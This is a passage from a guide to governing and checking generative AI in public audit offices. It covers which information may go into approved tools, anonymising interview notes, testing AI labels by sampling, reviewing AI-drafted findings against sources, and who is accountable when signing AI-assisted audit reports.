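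Some government departments are less strict. The records-management association RIMPA (2026) describes one Australian department's guidance, which limits public tools to unclassified information but allows approved tools such as Copilot to receive broader categories under certain conditions. Unclassified information can include more than public information, since a department may have many routine memos it has neither classified nor published. An audit office shouldn't copy this rule unchanged, because much of the information it holds belongs to others.

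### What changes with an enterprise tool

The Australian National Audit Office's (ANAO) 2024 guideline didn't apply to enterprise tools. Its later policy does, and lets audit teams use AI if they document and check that use. However, ANAO's June 2026 statement doesn't specify which kinds of audit information may go into Copilot, or whether some are too sensitive for it.

That question matters because Copilot draws on emails, documents, meetings, chats and calendars held in Microsoft's systems, as well as what the user types. If an auditor moved from a defence audit to the insulation audit last month and can still open the defence folder, a question about late payments might bring back material from both audits. Before turning on such an assistant, an office should therefore check who has access to which folders and remove access that people no longer need.

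ANAO rates Copilot as low risk, but a rating for a whole application is a poor guide to the risk of a particular task. Staff might use Copilot to draft an agenda or to sort witness statements. ANAO's requirement to document audit uses during planning helps because the team has to describe what it wants the tool to do.

### Which rules are binding

Staff need to know which parts of an AI policy they must follow, and this may not be clear from a document's title. In its *Audit Manual*, ANAO prints binding text in bold under the heading "Policy" and puts advice under "Guidance". The Auditor-General must approve any substantial departure from policy, and may do so only in rare and exceptional circumstances. Staff must also follow the Corporate Management Group's policies where these are relevant to audits. That group issued the 2024 AI document, so its rule that staff "must not" enter audit information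 was presumably binding, even though ANAO called the document a "guideline". Other parts were softer, such as the statement that staff "should consider" marking briefings that AI helped to write.

IDI separates rules from advice more clearly. Its staff and anyone working on its behalf must follow five rules:

- Review and validate all AI output before using it, and keep full human responsibility for it.
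- Use only approved tools for confidential, sensitive or personal information and for anything that partners have provided.
- Never use an IDI email address or password to register for an unapproved tool, and avoid using an IDI telephone number.
- Follow IDI's code of ethics and its other policies.
- Ask the IT team when they need guidance or support in using, testing or introducing AI.

Staff must also promptly report their own breaches, whether deliberate or accidental, and any misuse they see or suspect. IDI must train its staff. The rest of the policy lists "best practices", which create no further obligations.

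IDI only advises staff to have a specialist check AI-written code before it runs in the organisation's systems, whereas VAGO requires the chief information officer's approval. IDI also advises against putting personal data into unapproved tools, although one of its mandatory rules already forbids this, so someone who read only the advice might think the ban was optional. An office that adapts IDI's policy should move the code check into the mandatory rules and delete the duplicate advice on personal data.

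The policy lists one approved tool, Microsoft Copilot within IDI's own Microsoft 365 environment. The list is in an annex that IDI can update without revising the policy. This is sensible because tools change much faster than the reasons for protecting information.

IDI and ANAO give opposite instructions on registering for AI tools with a work email address. IDI bans the use of its addresses with unapproved services, while ANAO told staff in 2024 to register for public tools with their work email and a new password, unless the tool worked without an account. ANAO's approach makes it easier to tell official use from private use. IDI's ban keeps its addresses from companies it hasn't vetted, but it may lead staff to use private accounts, which the organisation can't see. ANAO's rule seems better for an office that allows some work in public tools. An office that allows no such work has no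 reason to let staff register.

In 2025, the French Cour des comptes published two practical guides that draw on INTOSAI's standards, especially the code of ethics, according to *Two guides on generative artificial intelligence*, a notice on the website of Croatia's State Audit Office. The *Practical Guide to Generative AI for SAI Professional* introduces auditors to the technology and the precautions they should take. *Generative AI for External Audit* is more strategic and explores uses throughout the audit cycle.

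Guides like these are advice, so an auditor who departs from one hasn't necessarily broken a rule. But pasting a confidential file into a public chatbot could breach the code of ethics or national law, whatever the guide recommends.

The second French handbook starts with the stages of an audit, while IDI's guidance starts with tools and information and has almost nothing on particular audit tasks. That is understandable, because IDI supports audit offices and doesn't audit governments. Most offices will want both kinds of document: a page of rules that staff can remember, and a longer guide with examples that the office can revise as it learns.

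### Summarising 200 interview notes

Suppose the insulation team has notes from 200 interviews, 150 with householders, 38 with installers and 12 with staff in the regional offices. The notes contain names, addresses and some health details, such as asthma, which people tend to mention when they complain about damp. Two of the regional staff allege that a manager told inspectors to skip visits. An auditor wants AI to summarise all the notes by theme.

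How the information is classified largely determines which tools an auditor may use. The notes are audit evidence and contain personal data, so the rules of ANAO, VAGO and IDI would all bar auditors from entering them into public AI tools. Privacy law applies whichever tool the auditor uses.

The auditor therefore needs an enterprise tool that the office has approved for this kind of information. A Copilot button in Word doesn't prove approval, so the auditor should check the office's register or ask. The auditor should also find out where the tool will store the conversation and who else could open it.

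At ANAO, the team would have to document this use of AI in its audit planning. At VAGO, the engagement leader is accountable for how AI fits into the audit, and the Deputy Auditor-General must approve any high-risk use. Using an AI summary to find passages to read is probably not high-risk. The case for treating the use as high-risk is stronger if the team wants to publish a figure from the summary, such as the share of householders who never saw an inspector.

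The team should take out all 12 staff interviews and have a person read them instead. A leak could expose the two people who made the allegations, and a summary by theme could easily obscure what they said among 198 more ordinary conversations. A related ANAO rule requires teams to consider limiting access, even within the audit team, to records of interviews held under the Auditor-General's formal powers.

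The auditor should also check what the team told the interviewees. If the team promised that only the auditors would read the notes, it should get legal advice before entering them into a supplier's software.

That leaves 188 notes to edit. The auditor copies them, removes names, street addresses, telephone numbers and payment references from the copy, and gives each person a code such as H-014. The auditor keeps the list linking codes to names in a separate folder with restricted access. Remarks about health are also removed, unless the audit is examining damp. The region and installation date stay in, because the team would want to know if all the skipped inspections were in one place. The original notes remain unchanged in the working papers.

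Removing the names from 188 notes by hand could take days. The auditor might use AI instead, but it would process the names, so this step also needs an approved tool. Someone should also read a sample of the edited notes, because software that finds "Anna Schmidt" may miss an indirect description such as "the baker's wife across the road".

Even with codes in place of names, the notes aren't public information. "The only installer on the island" identifies a person without naming anyone, and someone with the list of codes can restore the names. VAGO's stricter rule is safer than letting staff use edited text in public tools, because an auditor with a deadline doesn't have to judge whether a stranger could identify the speaker. Some offices may be tempted to allow it anyway, since public tools are sometimes better than the approved one. Removing details is still worthwhile in an approved tool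 because it limits the damage if something goes wrong.

The summary needs the same protection as the notes, so the auditor can't run it through a free grammar checker. The auditor must also compare it with the notes before using it in the audit.

### Whether strict bans backfire

Strict bans may lead staff to use unapproved tools in secret. Brookes reported that ANAO had found more than a dozen federal agencies using AI without specific policies to manage its risks. But the finding is weak evidence about whether bans make secret use more common, because those agencies had no such policies to evade.

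A ban is easier to obey if staff already have an approved alternative. IDI approved Copilot in April 2026, before its rules took effect in June, and describes the rules' purpose as enabling responsible use of AI, "not to ban it". ANAO, by contrast, introduced its ban in October 2024 and was still trialling Copilot nine months later. Auditors outside the trial may have worked for many months under a strict ban with no approved assistant.

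If the approved tool is far worse than the free ones, or the office allows it only for emails and agendas, an auditor with 200 interviews to summarise will still be tempted to use an unapproved one. The office should find out which tasks staff want AI for, then either approve a tool that can do them or explain why staff have to do them by hand.

An audit office shouldn't allow confidential material into public AI tools. The team can correct a wrong summary before publication, but once a witness's name is on an outside company's servers, the office may never get it back. If staff are breaking this rule, the office has good reason to improve the approved tool and the training, and it may also need to simplify the rule.

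It is hard to know how often staff break such rules. ANAO stated in July 2025 that it had not identified any breaches in its use of AI, which is mildly reassuring, but an office can identify only the breaches that somebody reports or its systems detect. IDI requires staff to report their own breaches. VAGO tells staff not to keep mistakes secret, and its chief information officer monitors the use of AI. Monitoring may catch an upload from an office laptop, but not an auditor photographing a page with a private phone.

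## Checking AI output before it is used in an audit

An approved tool can give a wrong answer even when the team enters only permitted information, so somebody has to check the output before the team relies on it in the audit. How they should check it depends on what the team wants to use it for.

### A pointer or a piece of evidence

When an AI tool helps an auditor find a passage in board minutes, the minutes are still the evidence, and the tool only shows where to look. If it gives the wrong page, the auditor loses a little time, but the report is not affected.

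Suppose a tool goes through all 8,000 payment files in the insulation audit and labels 1,280 as having no inspector's certificate. If the office wants to publish that number, the labels become part of the evidence, because nobody has checked all the files by hand. The team then has to show that the labels are reliable, much as it would test a ministry's database before quoting totals from it.

An audit team can tell whether it is relying on AI output as evidence by imagining that everything the tool produced has been deleted. If the working papers would still support the finding, the team used the output only as a lead. Otherwise, the team has to test the output or replace it with other evidence.

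Auditors can easily make mistakes in checking AI output when they report that something did not happen. For example, an auditor might open both passages that the tool found and then write that the board discussed inspections only twice. The auditor has checked that those two discussions took place, but is relying entirely on the tool's search to rule out others.

### What the GAO requires

Under the GAO's August 2026 strategy, AI-generated content can inform an audit only if a person reviews it first, it is grounded in source material that others can verify, and the office discloses it. Human review here means checking the output against its sources, and grounding means tying each AI-generated statement to a source that the reviewer can open.

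An office needs both review and grounding, because either one alone can leave the sources unread. A reviewer can agree with every word of a fluent draft without opening a source, and a draft can cite a real page for every sentence even though nobody has read those pages.

The GAO lists a "human-in-the-loop" review policy and a standard for grounding AI output and verifying facts, which together should turn the rule into a procedure. It doesn't describe their contents or say whether they are in force. Since it rates this area of its work as only foundational, it is probably still writing them. An office that wants to copy the GAO's rule will have to work out the steps itself.

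The GAO also plans to extend its data reliability checks, already a standard part of its audits, to data and information generated by AI. This could matter more than the new documents, since an AI-made table of 8,000 payments would go through the same tests as a ministry's spreadsheet, and auditors already know how to do those tests. The chief data and analytics officer will also build systems to monitor where AI may be changing the agency's data. For example, if an AI tool turns blank cells into zeros while tidying a spreadsheet, every average the team later calculates from it may be wrong.

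According to the GAO, AI cannot replace first-hand evidence and direct observation from site visits and stakeholder input. In the insulation audit, the tool might correctly read a genuine certificate in the payment file for a house that has no insulation in the attic. Checking the AI's answer against the file would not reveal this because the file itself is wrong, so someone has to inspect the attic.

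### A Dutch audit that relied on AI

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Energiebesparing stimuleren of verplichten?* (2026) is a performance audit of Dutch energy-saving policy. Businesses and institutions that use more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity or 25,000 cubic metres of gas a year must take every energy-saving measure that pays for itself within five years. The government also encourages energy saving through at least 17 grants, tax breaks and other schemes. The auditors wanted to know whether the government was paying businesses to do what the law already required.

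Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues (2026) write in *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit* that they "relied heavily on AI" to analyse the data and map the overlap between the schemes and the obligation.

The auditors first interviewed the ministries and agencies that run the schemes. They found definite overlap in four schemes and possible overlap in another four. They then tried to calculate the amount of overlap in the four definite cases for each year from 2019 to 2024, but could not do so exactly because the responsible minister knew which businesses the obligation covered in only about 45 per cent of cases.

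They therefore made two estimates. The higher one included all support for measures on the official list of obligatory measures. The lower one included only the part of this support that went to businesses known to fall under the obligation. They identified these businesses by matching company registration numbers and addresses with reports that businesses had filed in 2019 and 2023.

The yearly results appear in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Very limited overlap between energy saving obligation and financial incentives* (2026), a short English summary.

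| Millions of euros | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the schemes | 286 | 328 | 522 | 802 | 1,104 | 1,226 |
| Overlap, lower estimate | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| Overlap, higher estimate | 5.2 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 12.2 | 51.4 | 44.4 |

The overlap rose in 2023, mostly because solar panels and heat pumps became obligatory while some schemes were still paying for them. Even then it came to at most 4.7 per cent of the schemes' cost. But in one scheme, the grants for amateur sports facilities, up to 39 per cent of the 2024 budget overlapped with the obligation.

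The Netherlands Court of Audit calls its estimates a minimum and a maximum, but explains in an annex why neither is a strict limit. The maximum may be too high because the sports grants data don't distinguish cavity-wall insulation, which is required, from floor insulation, which isn't. The maximum also leaves out the four schemes with possible overlap. The minimum may be too low because only 44 per cent of the businesses that had to file a report in 2023 did so. It may also be too high because some of the businesses it includes had exemptions.

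The annex is a good model for an audit office that has to publish an uncertain number, but it doesn't mention AI or give an error rate for any AI step. Both estimates depend on sorting and matching large numbers of records. If a tool wrongly labelled a grant for floor insulation as obligatory, the higher estimate would go up, and if it failed to recognise a company because its address was written differently, the lower estimate would go down. From the audit report alone, a reader can follow how the court reached €51.4 million but can't tell how much error the AI may have added.

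Eleven of the 17 schemes have at least partial safeguards against overlap, but the court's auditors did not check whether overlapping support had been paid anyway. Thousands of businesses and institutions had received support, so the check would have been very labour-intensive. AI might make such checks affordable in future, as long as the office also pays for testing the AI's work.

### Checking a summary

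An auditor has to check an AI summary's statements against the source to see whether they are true, and also read the source to see whether the summary leaves out anything important.

For the first comparison, the auditor can work through the summary like this:

1. Split it into single statements. "The board knew about the problem and took no action" contains two.
2. Open the source for each statement, rather than relying on a quotation that the tool supplies.
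3. Check that the passage supports the statement as strongly as the summary puts it, and for the same people and period. "Some inspectors were late" doesn't support "inspectors were late".
4. Recalculate every total and percentage.
5. Correct or delete whatever has no support.

The Dutch court's English summary is a good checking exercise because anyone can compare it with the full report. The summary gives the lower estimate for 2023 as €9.6 million, while the report's conclusions give €9.5 million. It also describes the higher estimate, €51.4 million, as 4.7 per cent of "nearly €1.2 billion". That percentage is right for the €1,104 million in the table, but €51.4 million is only 4.3 per cent of €1.2 billion. The report contains the same phrase, so an auditor who only traced the statement to its source would miss the error. These errors are tiny and don't affect the court's conclusion, but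 an AI summary can contain the same kind of error with a larger number.

For the second comparison, it helps to list what the summary should cover before reading it. The auditor can then read in full the parts of the source where reservations tend to appear, such as the methods annex, the notes and the auditee's reply. Searching the source for phrases like "except" or "did not check" is quick and often useful. It also helps to read a few pages at random and check whether the summary left out anything it should have included. Asking the AI what it omitted may turn up something useful, but the answer is only a lead to check, since the tool may miss the same passage twice.

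The Dutch summary has omissions too. It names the four schemes with certain overlap but leaves out the four with possible overlap. It mentions that 11 schemes have measures to prevent overlap, but not that the auditors didn't check whether those measures had worked. These omissions are reasonable in a short news item, but the unchecked grants may be the most useful part of the report for an auditor planning a similar audit in another country, so a reviewer has to know what the summary is for before judging what it leaves out.

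If the source is only 20 or 30 pages long, the auditor should probably just read it.

### Checking how AI has sorted documents

The team can't trace 8,000 labels one by one, so it has to test a sample. In the insulation audit, the auditors first agree on what counts as a missing certificate, including whether to count one that is unsigned or dated a week after payment. They then draw 500 files at random and label them by hand without looking at the AI's labels. Two people should label some of the same files independently. If they often disagree, the team needs a clearer definition before it can attribute errors to the tool.

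Suppose the comparison comes out like this:

| | AI: certificate missing | AI: certificate present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors: missing | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Auditors: present | 8 | 402 | 410 |
| Total | 80 | 420 | 500 |

Precision is the share of flagged files that have the problem, which here is 72 out of 80, or 90 per cent. Recall is the share of files with the problem that the tool flagged, which here is 72 out of 90, or 80 per cent. With low precision the team gets many false alarms, and with low recall it misses many real cases.

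When most files are in order, overall agreement with the auditors is a poor measure of how well a tool finds the ones that aren't. The tool agreed with the auditors on 474 of the 500 files, or 95 per cent, and a supplier might prefer to advertise that figure. But a tool that labelled every certificate as present would have agreed with them on 82 per cent without finding any of the missing certificates.

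Low precision often does less harm than low recall. If an auditor opens every flagged file before anyone accuses the ministry of anything, the false alarms only waste the auditor's time. The 18 missed files are worse because nobody has a reason to open them.

The sample also lets the team correct the AI's total. The tool flagged 1,280 of the 8,000 files. If 90 per cent of those flags are right, they identify 1,152 missing certificates. Of the 420 files in the sample that the tool passed, 18 (4.3 per cent) had no certificate. Applying this rate to all 6,720 files the tool passed adds 288. The estimate is therefore 1,440 missing certificates, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 160.

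The office could publish that estimate because it no longer depends on the tool being right. The AI's labels still narrow the margin of error. If the auditors had used only their own 500 labels, they would have reached the same estimate with a margin of about 270.

The test's estimate of recall rests on only 90 files, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent. A random sample may also be no use for finding out how well the tool detects a rare problem. If one file in 1,000 contains an allegation of fraud, a sample of 500 will probably contain none, and the team will not learn whether the tool can find them. The team would also need to search in other ways, or have people read the files most likely to contain such allegations.

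Auditors may also want to reword their instructions to the tool after seeing its mistakes. The ECA's pilot with audit checklists suggests that this can help a lot. But if the team keeps rewording until the tool does well on the same 500 files, the result will overstate how accurate the tool is on other files. The team should test the final instructions on a fresh sample. It should also run them twice on the same files to see how many labels change.

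Counting files can mislead when the amounts differ. The Netherlands Court of Audit gives the example of a greenhouse grower who receives €500,000 for LED lighting and a sports facility that receives €100,000 for the same thing. Missing the grower distorts the total as much as missing five such facilities. If the finding is an amount of money, the team should check the largest payments individually and sample the rest.

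### Checking what the AI did not flag

Auditors often use AI to narrow a large set of records down to a few suspicious ones, and may then be tempted to check only those. Willig and Schreyer (2026), both at the Swiss Federal Audit Office, include a conceptual diagram of this kind of work in *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce*. In the diagram, an auditor asks an AI agent to find suspicious journal entries, the individual records that make up an organisation's accounts. The agent extracts 15,420 entries, marks 127 as anomalies and ranks 23 of them as high-risk. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real audit.

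Willig and Schreyer suggest that the auditor can then concentrate on the high-risk items. They also stress that the agent's output cannot replace the auditor's judgement, and that evidence from such a system requires "validated tool logic" and a clear record of how the system produced it. Checking the 23 flagged entries would not be enough to validate the system, because this can reveal false alarms but not bad entries that the agent failed to flag.

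The other 104 anomalies are few enough for the auditor to examine one by one. The agent did not flag the remaining 15,293 entries. Suppose the auditor draws 300 of these at random, checks each against its invoice and approval, and finds nothing wrong.

Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 unflagged entries is reassuring, but only up to a point. If 1 per cent of the unflagged entries were wrong, each draw would have a 99 per cent chance of picking a correct one, and the chance of drawing 300 correct entries in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. An error rate above 1 per cent would make such a sample even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate. For a sample with no errors, this limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.

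One per cent of 15,293 is about 153, so even after finding no errors in a sample of 300 entries, the auditor can't rule out about 153 bad entries among those the agent didn't flag. Even if all 127 anomalies were real problems, 153 missed entries would mean that the agent had found only 127 out of 280, a recall of 45 per cent. The auditor can conclude from the clean sample that errors are rare among the unflagged entries, but not that the agent found most of them.

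If one of the 300 is wrong, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, or some 240 entries. The auditor should also find out why the agent missed that entry, because it may have missed others for the same reason. For example, the agent may have overlooked every payment that someone split into two to stay below an approval limit.

Whether 153 possible errors are acceptable depends on the entries. If they are all small travel claims, the auditor may accept that number. If one could be a €5 million transfer, the number is clearly not acceptable, and a random sample of 300 would probably miss that transfer. The auditor should therefore check all the largest entries separately, regardless of the agent's output.

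All of this assumes that the person checking the 300 entries would recognise a bad one, but people often miss errors when they review machine output.

### Checking a draft finding

A draft finding is harder to check than a label because it contains a chain of reasoning. A reviewer can check it against the four parts of a finding in the Yellow Book: the rule, the facts, the cause and the effect. The Dutch audit shows what can go wrong with each part.

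The reviewer should open the rule and check that it applied on the date in question. The Dutch list of obligatory measures changed in July 2023, so the auditors compared earlier grants with the 2019 list and later ones with the new list. An AI draft that applied the new list to a grant from March 2023 might include a false finding that a ministry had subsidised a measure that was already obligatory. A reviewer who checked only that the measure was on the list would miss the mistake, because the reference would be real.

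People also make mistakes about rules. The court's own draft stated that businesses could deduct the cost of energy-saving measures from their tax, when they can only deduct it from their taxable profit. The court corrected this error after sending the draft to the minister, and also corrected a passage that attributed a programme to the wrong minister.

To check the facts, the reviewer traces every number, name and date to the working papers and repeats the calculations. A source can also be wrong or disagree with another. The court reported that a grant scheme for sustainable energy overlapped with the obligation in 2023, and that the ministry changed its rules on 1 July 2023. But in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government gave the date of the change as 1 January 2023. An AI draft could cite those answers accurately and still contradict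 the audit. The reviewer has to notice the conflict and settle it, preferably from the text of the scheme.

The stated cause of a problem probably needs the most scrutiny. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any problem, and "weak coordination between ministries" would fit many audits. The Dutch auditors found different causes in different schemes. The health ministry, which runs the sports grants, didn't know about the energy-saving obligation. The agriculture ministry knew about it, and knew it would soon cover greenhouses, but still opened a scheme that overlapped with it. The records of who received which grant look much the same in both cases. To tell the two causes apart, auditors have to ask people or find documents that show what the ministry knew at the time. If the working papers contain no such evidence, the reviewer should delete the cause, even if it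 sounds plausible.

A draft that said "The government wasted €51.4 million in 2023" would exaggerate the court's finding. The amount is the higher of two estimates, and some of it went to businesses that may not have been under any obligation. The court also accepted that paying for obligatory measures can be efficient, for instance if a business could not otherwise afford them. It criticised the ministers for having no evidence that this was the case. A reviewer should check verbs such as "wasted" against the evidence as carefully as the numbers.

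The European Court of Auditors may use AI to generate draft observations that auditors then refine, with careful monitoring to keep human judgement central. However, auditors who start from the AI's text will tend to improve its wording without questioning its reasoning. It would be safer for them to first write rough notes on the observation's four parts from the working papers, then compare these with the AI's draft. This takes longer, but it gives them a basis for challenging the draft.

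The audit office shouldn't leave mistakes for the auditee to catch. If a ministry finds an invented regulation in the draft, it may reasonably wonder whether the rest is accurate.

### What checking costs

Checking AI output takes time, which enthusiasts for AI tend to leave out of their calculations. The European Court of Auditors expects that people will have to check that AI agents' outputs rely on trustworthy sources, are complete and are free from bias. It warns that estimates of efficiency gains should take this work into account, since some benefits "may not be achieved immediately". The same applies to simpler tools, because somebody has to check their output too.

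Checking time varies a lot by task. Reading a page might take two minutes, tracing a statement three and checking a payment file six. These are guesses, and each office should substitute its own figures.

| Task | Without AI | Checking the AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising 300 pages | 10 hours of reading | 3 hours to trace 60 statements, plus perhaps 2 hours to look for omissions |
| Summarising 30 pages | 1 hour of reading | About 1 hour |
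| Labelling 8,000 payment files | 800 hours | 50 hours for a sample of 500, plus the time to open flagged files |

AI saves the most work on large sets of similar documents, because the sample that auditors check doesn't have to grow in proportion to the set. For 80,000 payment files, a sample of 500 would still give a fairly good estimate of precision and recall. AI may save no work on a short document. It probably saves little on a draft finding, because an auditor has to check the rule, the evidence and the reasoning whether AI or a person wrote the first version.

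Stronger assurance also takes much more time. In the Swiss example, checking 300 entries at five minutes each takes 25 hours. To lower the upper limit from about 153 missed entries to 15, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 2,800, which would take more than 230 hours. Few teams would spend that long, so they should decide before they begin how many misses they can accept.

An office can save some of this time by reusing the results of earlier tests. If a tool has done well at finding certificates in one grant scheme, a second team with similar files might start with a smaller sample. The second team should still test the tool, because its files may come from a ministry that uses a different form, and the supplier may have changed the model since the first test.

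Staff also need practice in checking. The Swedish National Audit Office decided to learn by using AI rather than by studying it first. *From Mystery to Practice* (Gellerbrant Hagberg, 2026), written by Sweden's Auditor General, describes six months of using Microsoft Copilot throughout the office, with more extensive use in performance audits. The office chose existing secure tools and encouraged staff to experiment in their daily work. Gellerbrant Hagberg concludes that the change is mainly in how employees think rather than in the technology.

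Six months of daily use is good evidence that an office can get its performance auditors to work with AI without a large technical project, but it does not measure how often Copilot was right or how many hours it saved once checking time is counted. The judgement also comes from the head of the office that made the choice.

There is a good case for the Swedish approach, because an auditor who has used a tool for months should know its weaknesses better than one who has only attended a course. But auditors learn those weaknesses only if they find the tool's errors, and one who accepts 50 summaries without opening the sources will find few of them. An office that wants staff to learn through practice could have them run the tool on an audit they finished last year. They already know what is in the file, so they can check whether the summary mentions details such as a problem recorded deep in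 the minutes.

In live audits, the engagement leader should include time for checking AI output in the audit plan. If the hours don't fit, the team can still give the AI a smaller task or do the work by hand. Two days before the publication deadline, it will have neither option, and someone will be tempted to treat a quick read-through as a review.

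## Signing AI-assisted findings

After the team has checked the AI's output, a named person or body must sign off on the audit work or report, which means taking responsibility for it on record. Several people usually sign at different stages, and each can easily assume that someone else checked the AI's output carefully.

### Who answers for what

Following an error is the easiest way to see how responsibility divides. In the insulation audit, one region sends its 600 payment files too late to be included in the 500-file sample the team uses to test the AI tool. Inspectors there write their certificates by hand. The tool can't read the handwriting and labels 400 of the files as having no certificate. The office publishes a total for files without certificates that is several hundred too high, and the ministry notices a month later.

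The auditor who ran the tool is responsible for how they used it. They should have known whether the office had approved the tool for such files, and they should have told the engagement leader that the test left out a region. They also have to disclose that they used AI, because a table of results looks much the same whether or not AI produced it. Emanuele Fossati, who heads AI strategy at the European Court of Auditors (ECA), writes in ECA Journal that auditors assess and adapt what an AI agent proposes and "ultimately take responsibility for" it.

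The engagement leader answers for whether the checks were good enough but doesn't have to repeat them. In this case it would have been enough to ask whether the test covered every region, or why two-thirds of the certificates were missing in one region and far fewer elsewhere. Engagement leaders may not be neutral about the tool, though. In its AI strategy, the European Court of Auditors gives managers a "pivotal role" in encouraging their teams to use AI, and a manager who has persuaded a team to use a tool may be slow to reject its results.

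That is one reason to have a quality reviewer from outside the team. The reviewer is responsible for challenging the finding, but the team remains responsible for the finding itself. The reviewer could start with the finding that depends most on AI and ask what would be left of it if the output were wrong. Reviewers may soon use AI too. Ioanna Metaxopoulou, the ECA director responsible for audit quality control, told ECA Journal that her directorate plans an AI assistant for the initial review of draft reports. It might catch inconsistencies that a tired reader would miss, but if the same model helped write the draft, it may well overlook its own mistakes.

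The auditor general may have done nothing wrong but still has to correct the report and explain the error to parliament. Blaming the engagement leader or the software would not be adequate, because the auditor general decides how the office works, including how much time and training people get for checking. Inside the office, the people who approved the tool may share the blame if they never considered how it would handle handwriting. The supplier didn't make the finding, though it might owe the office compensation under its contract.

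Bodies outside public audit take the same position. In September 2026, Accountancy Europe's *Generative AI in audit and assurance* (2026), aimed mainly at small firms, left responsibility for evidence and conclusions with the engagement team. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), firms' obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

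Naming individuals may also make people more careful. In ECA Journal, Anna Zygierewicz, a strategy officer at the ECA, cites research suggesting that delegating to a machine "may reduce the moral cost of cheating". Few auditors would invent a number, but some might accept a convenient one from a tool without checking it closely.

### When members or judges decide together

An auditor general can call in the engagement leader and refuse to sign until the answers are satisfactory. Responsibility is harder to assign when a group decides. Under the rules of procedure published by EUR-Lex (2020), the ECA acts "as a collegial body". It adopts its reports by majority. Its president is only "first among equals", according to The Brussels Times' *Reelected president of EU's watchdog faces audit challenges in troubling times*. A president's signature on a report therefore records a collective decision,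 not a personal guarantee that the facts are right.

Under the ECA's *Implementing rules* (2021), the member who leads an audit remains responsible to the chamber and the full court for how information about that audit is handled.

Pierre Moscovici led one such institution, the French Cour des comptes, from 2020 to 2025 and joined another, the ECA, in January 2026. He told ECA Journal that in France members write reports themselves, supervise the audits and debate the results. He finds the ECA's college "more a board", whose members guide the staff, decide on what the staff present and sometimes correct it. He says of a report he leads that "it is not my report but the report of this institution". He thinks members should neither let staff do whatever they want nor redo all their work.

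If a French member uses AI to draft a report, colleagues can question the person who used the tool. At the ECA, an auditor may have used it months before the vote. The reporting member should therefore give the chamber a short note beforehand on any finding that depends on AI output. The note should explain how the staff tested the output and how often it was wrong, but it doesn't need to list every sentence polished with AI. Members can then ask for more work or drop the finding, rather than vote without knowing that the team had used AI.

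A court of accounts needs stricter rules when it decides whether an official must repay money, regardless of any duties under the EU AI Act. If a judge privately asked a chatbot whether the official broke the rule and then repeated its argument in the deliberations, the other judges would take it for their colleague's own view, and the official would have no chance to reply. A court could prevent this by requiring that any AI output that might influence a judgment either goes into the case file, where the official's lawyer can read it, or stays out of the deliberations. The judges who sign the judgment must also be able to defend its reasoning as their own.

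### The UK regulator's guidance

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on generative and agentic AI on 30 March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator in the world. The FRC was not responding to poor audits, and it did not change the rules on responsibility: "the human auditor is always accountable". In practice, the firm and its Responsible Individuals, the people who may sign audit reports on its behalf, are accountable.

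The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for the central teams in audit firms that develop AI tools and the methods for using them. As well as wrong answers from AI, it covers the risk that an auditor may misread a correct one, for example by treating a summary of a contract's lease clauses as a summary of the whole contract. It also covers the risk that the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when everyone follows it. An engagement leader is unlikely to notice a faulty method, so it makes sense that the firm is accountable too.

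Firms can reduce these risks by designing the tool well, testing it before use (which the FRC calls certification), training staff and setting rules for them, and having people review the output. They can do less of one if they do more of another. If a tool does well in tests and staff know how to use it, the review can be lighter. If auditors write their own prompts, the central tests reveal less about what the tool will do, so the review may have to be more thorough. Firms usually can't examine a model's training data, and often can't examine its internal logic. The FRC thinks firms can still use such a model, but it puts more weight on testing the output, including in unusual cases.

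The FRC describes a hypothetical firm that uses AI to summarise board minutes. Its auditors must still read the minutes themselves. The firm considered whether a more complex tool might make this unnecessary, but doubted that current models were consistent enough.

In another example, AI reads a company's contracts to find those most likely to have led to misstated revenue. The tool looks for terms such as refunds and contingent payments, evaluates harder points such as when control passes to the customer, and calculates a risk score. Auditors test the contracts that score above a set threshold, but nobody reviews each contract's score. The firm relies on its earlier tests, on auditors noticing results that don't fit what they know of the company, and on the tool flagging uncertain cases for human review.

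I would not rely much on the tool to flag when a person should check its output, since the FRC also warns that such tools can give wrong answers that sound confident.

The hypothetical firm tests this with deliberately ambiguous contracts. The example is still persuasive because the AI only chooses which contracts people will examine, and the firm's other work also provides evidence about revenue. In a performance audit, a total based on AI labels may be the only evidence for a finding, so the example doesn't justify skipping human review there.

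The FRC doesn't set an acceptable error rate and leaves that to professional judgement, as it does most other choices. Whoever signs a finding therefore has to explain why the checks were enough for that particular use of AI, because showing that the office followed the guidance isn't a sufficient defence.

The guidance reaches public audit mainly through contracts. Many audit offices hire private firms for some of their financial audits, and those firms use their own tools. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists current and potential uses such as matching supporting documents to samples. The firm is accountable for the quality of its work, but an auditor general who issues the opinion still answers to parliament for that opinion. In the FRC's examples, the firm keeps most of the documentation about a tool centrally, outside the audit file. An audit office should insist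 on a contractual right to see the results of the firm's tests of the tool. Otherwise its auditor general has to trust a certificate without knowing what the firm tested.

The FRC also supervises the UK's auditors general when they act as statutory auditors of companies, so its views matter more in those audits. In performance audits, and in other countries, the guidance applies only if an office chooses to adopt it. Offices can borrow from it most easily for financial audits, where public and private auditors follow much the same international standards.

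### What a signature should attest

A person who signs an AI-assisted finding should know about any use of AI that could have changed the finding, such as searching or sorting evidence, translating it or drafting conclusions. They don't need to know about trivial uses, such as correcting punctuation. The engagement leader should ask each team member directly, because people may not mention a tool, such as a translation site, that they don't think of as AI.

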